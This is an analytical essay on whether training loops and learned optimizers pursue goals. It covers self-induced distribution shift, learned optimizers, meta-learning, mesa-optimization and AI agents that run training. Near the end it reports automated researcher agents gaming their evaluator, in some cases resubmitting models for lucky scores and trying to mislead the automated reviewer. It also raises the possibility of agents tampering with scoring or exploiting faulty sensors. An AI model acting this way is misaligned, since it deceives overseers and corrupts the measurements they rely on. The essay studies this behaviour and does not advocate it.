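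They built two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests, so that difficulty alone wouldn't keep a learner from acting on a revealed incentive. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number reduces the variance of the second at the next step. If both variances are normally 1 and the second drops to 0 when reduced, always predicting 0 and 0 gives an average total squared error of 2, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second gives about 1.25.

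The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but constant defection earns −0.5 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. The learner used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so its updates counted only the immediate reward. It passes the test by defecting, because cooperating would mean it was giving up immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

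Plain training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the step size. It trains many learners side by side and scores them at regular intervals, each time replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly altering the settings. Because it copies parameters as well as settings, it can select directly for learners that shift their own data.

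The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed, predicting above 0.5 in the first test and cooperating in the second. Larger populations and shorter intervals between scorings made failure more common. Two programs with the same stated objective can therefore differ in whether they exploit their influence over their data.

One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues propose is that the outer loop may score learners over a longer period than the inner updates do. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

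Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which the researchers attribute to correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it already benefits from its earlier cooperation. Among cooperators, a learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and gets copied. If it defects again, it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0, and may be replaced.

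Correlation can have this effect without any outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 should also learn to defect, but it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Its experience consisted largely of cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, so it underestimated the immediate advantage of defecting. This bias made it look patient. Without the special starting point used in these runs, the learner always came to defect.

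The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner takes its place. In the unit tests, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of plain training, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of 10 with one-step intervals. No Q-learning run with swapping settled into mostly cooperating.

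A third experiment simulated a news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training with 20 learners raised accuracy faster than plain training, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Since any recommender shifts users in this simulation, comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Population-based training was associated with more shift than plain training above 60% accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy.

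Context swapping failed in this experiment. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the news service ended up with different users, who needed different recommendations. They also call the simulation extremely crude. The experiment is weaker evidence than the unit tests, where the alternative to exploiting the shift is much clearer.

### Learners that make their own data

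Self-training is another way a model can affect its own training data. The model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on the labels it is most confident about. *Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024) treats self-training as one of a family of methods that also includes bandit algorithms. The paper distinguishes convergence, where the model fits the data it has brought about, from a look-ahead optimum, where no other combination of model and resulting data would have done better. It proves that these methods converge to an approximately optimal model under certain conditions, such as removing data as well as adding it. When those conditions hold, ignoring the model's effect on its data may therefore raise the final loss only slightly.

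*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) examines language models that update their weights after every chunk of text. When the current model wrote its own training text, the output became almost entirely repetitive. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the text instead, the learner's weights moved further, but the measured damage was about 98% smaller. Feedback from the model to its own training text therefore explains nearly all the damage, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading degraded text from the effect of learning from it.

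Repetitive text is easy to predict, but it doesn't prove that the training process simplified its data in order to lower its loss, because chance can produce the same result. Suppose a model chooses between two words with equal probability, and each round of training fits it to 10 words that it has just written. If seven of them are the first word, that word's probability becomes 0.7. Eventually all 10 will be the same word, the other will never appear again, and the loss on the model's own text will be zero. Biologists find the same drift in small populations, and it can happen without any reward for making text predictable.

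*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic text makes the model match that mixture, and that a relatively small share of real data is enough to stabilize it. If a tenth of the data is real and the samples are very large, the gap between the model's word frequencies and the real ones shrinks by a tenth each round. The update rule just fits the model to the real data, whereas an agent that wanted predictable text would treat that data as an obstacle.

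The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that some methods for reaching stability may implicitly favour models whose data vary less. Even this can happen without steering, because a model that changes randomly from round to round will tend to stay longest where its data are least noisy.

Sometimes the users in such a loop are the ones who look ahead. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) models people who alter their data because they expect a platform to retrain on it. Job applicants, for example, might avoid a popular keyword because they expect it to lose its value. Individuals who anticipate one another like this end up no better off once retraining settles down. A group that coordinates can steer the model to a better result for itself, depending on how its interests align with the platform's loss. The platform's update rule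 only fits the data it receives.

### Selecting for influence

"It aims at low loss" predicts the behaviour of ordinary retraining poorly. In the sales example, retraining raised the error from 2 to 5. The prediction is better when the training loop scores each version of a model after its effects show up in the data, and when each version stays in the environment it has changed. It is also better when training gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. Companies come close to such a loop when they test versions on live users, as Cursor does with its coding model. If one version made its users easier to please, a long enough comparison could favour that version for this reason, even if the change in users affected none of the gradient steps.

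Training can still change the world after the incentive to do so is removed. In the sales example, retraining didn't account for its effect on buyers, yet it raised average sales from 1 to 2. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them.

Even a loop that rewards influence doesn't pursue it the way a person pursues a goal. When context swapping sent the benefits of cooperation to other learners, population-based training kept copying the best 20%, and cooperation became rare. It didn't search for a way to stop the swapping. Swapping failed in the news simulation, but that isn't a counterexample, because nothing in the program detected the swapping or worked around it.

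The selected learners needn't pursue influence either. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It doesn't represent the next step or its reward, so a frozen copy would fail the devaluation test. A model that represented its effect on later data and had low loss as a goal could pass. The goal would then belong to the model, not to the loop that produced it, which had only selected for good scores.

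## Whether learned optimizers undo the distinction between trainer and trained

In the examples so far, a person wrote the update rule and the rule changed a network. But researchers also train networks to do the updating, and some trained networks keep learning after their weights stop changing. In both cases, training produced the learning algorithm, so conclusions about gradient descent may not apply to it.

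### Three levels of optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues put the base optimizer in the middle of three levels. A meta-optimizer above it may have the task of producing a good base optimizer, as when a program learns to tune gradient descent. The base optimizer may in turn produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that runs its own search.

In meta-optimization (the top level), somebody has set optimization itself as the task, whereas in mesa-optimization (the bottom level), the task is something else, such as getting through a maze, and the model plans routes only because planning helps.

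"Risks from Learned Optimization" cites a 2016 paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues both as a case of meta-learning that tunes gradient descent and as evidence that a network can learn an optimization algorithm, which a mesa-optimizer would have to do. Citing it for both isn't a mistake, but it suggests that the distinction between trainer and trained may not sort systems into separate kinds.

### Networks that output parameter updates

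Gradient descent changes a model's parameters θ by subtracting α*g*, where *g* is the gradient and α the step size. A learned optimizer replaces this product with the output of a small network:

θ ← θ − U(*g*; ψ).

Here ψ is the network's own weights, which an earlier training run set. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case in which U is α*g* and α is the only adjustable number. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

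Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) scaled up this idea in *VeLO*. They used an evolution strategy to search for values of ψ that give a low training loss at the end of a run, and scored each version of the rule by training a whole model with it. The search took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's machine-learning chips). On a benchmark of 83 tasks, VeLO always needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned step size, and it was more than four times as fast on about half of them.

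Scoring a learned optimizer only on the final loss allows it to take odd routes to the minimum. Take the loss (*x*² + 4*y*²)/2, which is 2.5 at the starting point (1, 1). A gradient step of size *h* multiplies *x* by 1 − *h* and *y* by 1 − 4*h*, so one step of size 1 and one of size 0.25 reach the minimum in either order.

| Step sizes | Loss at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
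| 1, then 0.25 | 2.5 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.25, then 1 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0 |

Both orders get a perfect score in a search based on the final loss, but the second scores better in a search based on the average loss. Metz and colleagues found that rules trained on the final loss can let the loss level off, or in extreme cases rise, for part of a run.

Plain gradient descent failed the earlier detour test, but a learned optimizer can raise the loss temporarily to reach a lower one later if the outer search has favoured doing so. VeLO also receives the current training loss, so it could respond when a run starts to diverge. But a detour doesn't require planning, since a fixed list of two step sizes is enough to produce the one in the example. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) also points out that an engineer has to give VeLO the number of training steps in advance. VeLO uses this number to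 estimate how much training remains, so a run that ends early may stop partway through a sequence of updates suited to a longer run.

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) produced the rule in *Celo2* in only 4.5 GPU-hours. The search, again by a form of evolution strategy, adjusted a small network to lower the average loss over a training run on four tasks, each classifying 8 × 8 pixel images. They then used the rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the models in the search. They report that training stayed stable and that the rule outperformed both VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

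Much of Celo2 is still hand-designed. The user chooses the step size and its schedule, and fixed formulas rescale the network's output before it reaches the parameters. Hand-designed rules also remain competitive. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved on Celo2 for a model of the same size, but Muon, a hand-designed rule, reached the lowest loss on held-out text.

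The three levels fit these cases fairly well. The evolution strategy is the meta-optimizer, the learned rule is the base optimizer, and the language model is the trained model. The search for Celo2 did not use the language model's loss. An engineer supplies that loss later through its gradients, as with gradient descent. However, Metz and colleagues trained VeLO partly on tasks that involved training other learned optimizers. On those tasks, VeLO was a meta-optimizer while the evolution strategy was still training it.

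### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

With a learned optimizer, a person still writes the loss that the model is supposed to lower. The page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a network supplies the loss as well. The page summarizes their *Nature* paper on DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule found by an automated search.

In DiscoRL, the policy makes extra predictions with no assigned meaning, whereas Q-learning predicts future reward. A second network, the meta-network, uses these predictions and the rewards the policy has received to define a loss for both the policy and the predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the update rule it defines is also random at first.

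To improve the meta-network, Oh and colleagues use it to train a large population of policies, each in its own environment. They measure how well the policies perform and compute a meta-gradient, which indicates how to change the meta-network so that the policies it trains do better. This is a gradient-based search over the meta-network's weights, with the policies' performance as its objective.

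Oh and colleagues discovered one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two sets of environments not used in the search, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these two sets to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL outperforms or competes with the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more varied environments. Some of the predictions anticipated large rewards and how random the policy's choices would soon be. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also used a search to choose both what to predict and how to learn from it.

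Here it's harder to say what the base optimizer optimizes. Its updates lower a loss that no person wrote. The reward is an input to that loss, but the search scored the rule by how well its policies performed, not by how low they got the loss. If someone later uses Disco103 to train a policy in a new game and the policy earns more reward, that is because the search kept a rule for which lowering the loss tended to raise performance. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, good performance is the rule's purpose, while the meta-network's loss is what the updates reduce. In an unfamiliar environment, lowering that loss could fail to improve performance, much as a trained model's objective can differ from the loss it was trained on.

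The outer search for a learning rule can use methods other than meta-gradients. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of finding such rules, including evolution and language models that propose code.

### Networks that learn with fixed weights

The three levels are hardest to separate when the trained model and the learning algorithm are the same network. Two groups built such systems in 2016. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, in which a recurrent network's internal state adapts quickly to each task while ordinary training slowly builds knowledge shared across tasks.

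Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a similar network on two-armed bandits. Each episode had a new bandit and lasted 100 choices, and after every choice the network received its last action and reward as inputs. A model-free method adjusted the weights to raise total reward. After 20,000 episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on new bandits. The best versions of the network beat two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not the optimal method. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance.

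In another experiment, the network learned to give up immediate reward for information. Of 11 arms, one gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5. Choosing this informative arm yields 0.55 on average, whereas a random choice among the others yields 1.4. Over an episode of five choices, however, choosing the informative arm once and then the best arm four times yields 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until the best turns up yields 11. The trained network chose the informative arm first, and then the best arm.

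*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes the network more modestly, as having learned to act well in one large environment that it can only partly observe, because it can't see which task it faces. Its weights then contain a single fixed policy, and "learning" a new bandit means working out which bandit it is. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls the result a free-standing learning algorithm, which approximates the best possible policy if the network is flexible enough and training finds the global optimum. Both descriptions can fit the same choices by the network, so whether the frozen network is a learner or a policy is partly a matter of wording.

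Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also learn from their input. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that they do this by gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks which number goes with 3. One step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error, starting from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.1, gives a slope of 1 and so a prediction of 3. A simplified transformer layer can reach the same prediction by computing a weighted sum, 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3), without changing the network's own weights. A second step would raise the prediction to 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6.

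But a layer that only computes this sum can't follow the gradient of any other loss. It resembles the program that repeats "replace θ with 0.8θ + 0.6", which doesn't represent an objective. So a network can carry out gradient descent without being a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition.

The newest study, *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), examines transformers whose actions determine what they read next. It produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that rewarding only the final outcome makes models behave like planners. In its main task, a model must identify a hidden target and can call tools that give unreliable evidence at a cost before it answers. The outer search adjusts the transformer's weights by reinforcement learning, and its objective is a reward for either the outcome or each step's progress. The model's input includes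 the tool results but not the reward.

A small example shows why the choice of reward matters. Suppose one of two answers has an 80% chance of being right, each test is right 75% of the time, and each test reduces the final reward by 1%. Answering at once earns 0.80 on average. After one contrary result, the likelier answer would still be the better choice, with a 57% chance of being right, so testing once and then answering earns only 0.79. Two contrary results would make the other answer more likely, so a model that tests again after a contrary result earns 0.85. A model that looks only one step ahead therefore answers at once, while one that plans further ahead starts testing.

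Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit each step received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). As the credit rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the trained models went from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the planner. Over the same range, the actions that earned the most reward came to match the best actions for the final outcome in more than half of the test situations. Models trained on different rewards tracked the evidence about equally well, so the rewards seem to have mainly changed what the models did with the evidence.

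The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary language. It persisted when the researchers reworded the descriptions, but performance collapsed when they shuffled them. Still, the comparison only shows which of a few candidate algorithms a model's choices most resemble, and the tasks were small and artificial.

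In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate three algorithms, including Q-learning. With their weights fixed, the transformers closely reproduced Q-learning's updates and choices, although less well over longer runs. A trained model can thus run an algorithm that engineers use to train models.

### The objection from inner planners

Turner restricted his argument about reward to model-free policy-gradient methods. Some critics object that even these methods can produce a model that plans to get reward. If so, we can't determine what the trained system pursues from the outer learning rule alone. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an inner learning algorithm can have very different properties from the outer one that trained it.

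The earlier bandit policy, with only two logits, was slow to unlearn a preference for an arm that had stopped giving rewards, but a network with memory can adjust within a few draws. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and before each draw there is a 2% chance that they swap. A learner that starts out certain that arm A is good, and then draws it three times without reward, should assign a probability of about 63% to B now being the good arm. It should then switch to B, which a recurrent network can do without any change to its weights.

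Wang and colleagues also tested their network on a two-step task, in which each of two options usually leads to its own destination but sometimes to the other's. Suppose the network picks the first option but ends up at the second option's usual destination and gets a reward there. Simple reinforcement would make it repeat the first option, whereas a planner would switch to the second, which is more likely to lead back to that destination. The network's choices fitted what a planner would do, but Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations are possible.

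Evidence from inside a network is stronger. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers to read from its internal activity where it would later push each box. The decoded pushes formed connected routes, and the network sometimes replaced a short route that was blocked with a longer one. The researchers could steer the network's behavior by altering these internal plans.

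This is good evidence that a model-free rule can produce a planner, but not that the planner's goal is reward. The Sokoban network's observations show the board, and its decoded plans concern boxes and targets. The bandit network is a better example of a network that uses reward, since it performed at chance without the reward input. But a much simpler rule, such as "switch after three failures", could produce the right choices in the swapping bandit without a model of the bandit.

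### The reply that the outer rule stays the same

Defenders of Turner can accept all this and reply that the goal is in the trained system and the outer rule is unchanged. In the bandit experiments, the reward goes both to the network, as an input, and to the update rule that adjusts the weights.

Suppose engineers reverse only the copy of the reward that the trained network receives, so that a success looks like a failure. Within a few choices, the network will settle on the worse arm, even with its weights fixed. If they instead reverse only the copy that goes to the update rule, the network will at first keep choosing the better arm, and its behaviour will change only as further updates strengthen other choices. The network makes the fast adjustment, and the update rule responds to the rewards of sampled actions as it did before.

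The reply holds for the update rule but less clearly for the whole training process. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions produce the data for the next update. If the policy has already learned to give up reward to gain information, it will tend to do so during the rest of training, and the process will then contain something that explores in order to learn. This gives some support to treating the policy and update rule together as the agent, though the planning still happens in the policy.

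### A role or a kind of thing

The term "base optimizer" may name a role rather than a kind of thing. The cases support this, because they differ considerably in what does the searching and what the search produces.

| System | What the outer search adjusts | Method | Objective of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | An update rule | Evolution strategy | Low loss at the end of training |
| Celo2 | Part of an update rule | Evolution strategy | Low average loss during training |
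| DiscoRL | A network that defines a policy's loss | Meta-gradients | Good performance by the policies it trains |
| Recurrent bandit network | A policy with memory | Model-free reinforcement learning | High total reward over many tasks |
| Closed-loop transformer | A policy that reads its own history | Reinforcement learning | Reward for outcomes or for steps |

VeLO is a trained model in relation to the evolution strategy and a trainer in relation to the networks it updates, just as someone who rents a flat and sublets a room is both a tenant and a landlord. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, but whether a system is the *base* optimizer depends on what it trains and what trained it.

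Their task test is also hard to apply to the recurrent bandit network. The network's designers wanted a learning algorithm, which suggests meta-optimization. But the training objective was only reward, and learning helped the network earn it, which suggests mesa-optimization.

If "trainer" names a role, a finding about one trainer may not apply to others. Gradient descent doesn't plan, but a network that plans could in principle fill the same role. The results for VeLO and Celo2 don't require either rule to plan, so there is little evidence that a trainer of this kind exists, though it remains possible.

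A second possible conclusion is that the hand-written outermost loop is still special, because people gave it its objective. This is true when explaining why a learned optimizer behaves as it does. VeLO lowers losses because of the score that Metz and colleagues chose, and repeating the search with a different score would change every rule it produced.

But inner loops can also be given an objective from outside, since anyone who uses Celo2 supplies it with a new loss. It is also unclear which loop is outermost. Moudgil and colleagues compared several designs for their rule and kept what worked, so their research was a further search around the one in the code. A loop can also have an objective from outside without pursuing it, since an evolution strategy, like gradient descent, would follow a mistaken score as steadily as a correct one.

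## What follows when AI agents run the training

A learned optimizer such as VeLO doesn't have to plan, but researchers have begun to give part of the work of training to AI agents, which can. These agents are language models that run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Some write training code or choose training data for other models, and some rewrite the software they run on. The picture of a simple rule shaping a complex model fits these cases less well, because the agent proposing the changes may be as complex as the model they affect.

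### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that gives any version of the program one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
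2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The database stores the new program and its scores for use in later rounds, favouring good programs but also keeping a variety.

In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier, and the current version is right 86.2% of the time. Before the edit, the language model's reply contains an argument that the network is too simple and that more capacity and regularization would help it with new data. A random mutation comes with no such argument. But the evaluator scores only the edited program, so a bad argument for a good edit doesn't lower the score.

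The user's goal enters the system through both the evaluator and the language model's prompt. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, Novikov and colleagues made the evaluator round every number to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that only exact methods would count. They also asked the language model in ordinary English for solutions close to such numbers, an instruction that an evolution strategy could not have used.

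AlphaEvolve's results, from May 2025, include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that later matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

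People still do much of the work of deciding what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that best guided the system towards valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. Such a program would literally have a goal, because it would have to represent its utility to prove anything about it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proofs, which are impossible to find in practice, with tests.

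The system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model, whose weights never change, and a small amount of software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The procedure then tests the new agent and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

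After 80 rounds, performance had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another benchmark. When the original agent made all the edits instead, the gains came early and then tapered off.

The best agent's lineage included two drops in score. Unlike gradient descent in the earlier detour test, this system can go through a worse agent to reach a better one. It can do so because every archived agent has some chance of being a parent, not because anything in the procedure represents the later, better agent in advance.

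These results are also from 2025, and the model that made the edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. Zhang and colleagues' agents couldn't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents make even the procedure for modifying agents editable.

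| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Marked parts of a program | The agent's own software |
| What proposes the variants | A language model | The parent agent |
| What selects | The evaluator and the database | The tests and the parent-choosing rule |
| What reasons about ends | The language model, about the user's task; the user, about what to score | The parent agent, about how to code better; the researchers, about which tests to use |

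### Automated alignment researchers

In an August 2026 study, agents proposed how to train other models, and gradient descent then carried out their proposals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report work done largely at Anthropic with agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models:

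- sycophancy
- complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on a failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

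Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result each method closed on three to five tests, and used the geometric mean of those fractions as its score. They chose this rule to favour methods that improve results on every test. With two tests, closing 25% of each gap would score 0.25, while closing 40% of one and 10% of the other would score 0.2. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw.

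Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, a way of choosing that favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

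Two findings bear on whether these agents pursue a goal. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it worked better. A plain update rule never changes its method like this. Some agents also tried to raise their score without making a better model. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. Of these, 26 resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer.

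In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best data set brought that model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the ten failures.

### Research without a score to climb

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder kind of task: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

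The agents did all the engineering without help, but they judged their progress badly and rarely changed course. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same faults when run on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, but Kirgis and colleagues call both rejections unambiguous.

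Their main agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used. Agents using it abandoned methods that worked less well when they had a score, a leaderboard and a fresh start after every attempt, but persisted with unpromising ones when they had no reliable score. Some of the persistence in Chen and colleagues' loop may therefore come from the software around the agents, though this is only suggestive because the studies differ in many other ways. In one run on sycophancy, removing the forum where agents shared results reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%.

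### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

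By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work was at AL5, where a system would also identify the problem itself and deploy the solution. Anthropic's own models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

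An outside check followed in November, when METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, a secondary source, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. AI was mainly helping researchers, and it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

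These figures measure who does the work, not whose goals it serves. An agent at AL4 may plan an entire experiment, but a person still specified the experiment's purpose in the prompt.

### Whether the process contains an agent or is one

There is a good case that training now sometimes contains an agent. When a language model proposes the changes, variation is no longer blind, because the model reads scores, failure logs and earlier research first. If a user tells AlphaEvolve's language model to make a program faster instead of more accurate, its next edit will probably be different, even though the evaluator hasn't scored anything under the new request. The model's stated reasons may not be what produced an edit, but a user can test whether its edits depend on the goal by changing the request. If they do, and the model also changes its methods when they fail, "it is trying to make the program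 faster" can be literally true.

But a process can contain an agent without being one. The rule that the highest bid wins an auction has no goals, even though the bidders do. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's evaluator would score random edits the same way it scores a language model's. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as a fitness function in a loop that mimics natural selection. On this view, the evaluator is still a filter, and the language model only gives it better candidates.

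The proposer's goal can also differ from what the loop selects for. If someone changes the evaluator to reward speed but leaves accuracy as the goal in the prompt, the database will immediately start to favour fast programs. The language model will keep trying to improve accuracy, at least until the scores in its prompts lead it to do something else.

A proposer's preferences can persist even when the evaluator selects against them. Suppose a language model puts a certain feature into 90% of its edits, but the evaluator accepts only 10% of edits with the feature and 20% of those without it. Out of 1,000 edits, the evaluator accepts 90 with the feature and 20 without it, so 82% of the accepted edits have the feature. If the model put the feature into only half of its edits, that share would be a third. Further rounds of selection could reduce the share, but if a feature doesn't affect the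 score, its share depends on the proposer and on chance. Forecasting what such a loop will produce therefore requires knowing what the proposer tends to write as well as what the evaluator rewards.

| Claim | Whether it is literally true when agents run the training |
|---|---|
| The agent proposing changes is trying to raise the score | It can be, if its proposals depend on that goal and it changes its methods when they fail |
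| Gradient descent wants a low loss | No; agents may choose its loss and data, but it follows the same rule |
| The evaluator wants good programs | No; it applies the formula that someone gave it |
| The whole loop is trying to raise the score | Not merely because it contains an agent; the parts would have to act together as a group agent does |

The last claim would be more plausible if agents also decided what to score, when to stop and which results to reject, as laboratory staff do now. Letting agents edit the modification procedure is a step in this direction, but if the loop can't also rewrite its tests, it will still select for the same test results.

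Giving agents these decisions would also change how training responds to a faulty score. An agent running the drawer-opening robot's training could notice a reversed sensor, which gradient descent can't do, and might then either repair the sensor or use the fault to get a higher score. The agents that resubmitted the same model to try to exploit noise in the evaluator did something like the latter. Chen and colleagues warn that a more reward-seeking agent could tamper with the scoring itself. Hubinger and colleagues' caveat that the base optimizer isn't an intelligent agent still holds for gradient descent, but gradient descent is no longer the only thing that decides how a model changes.
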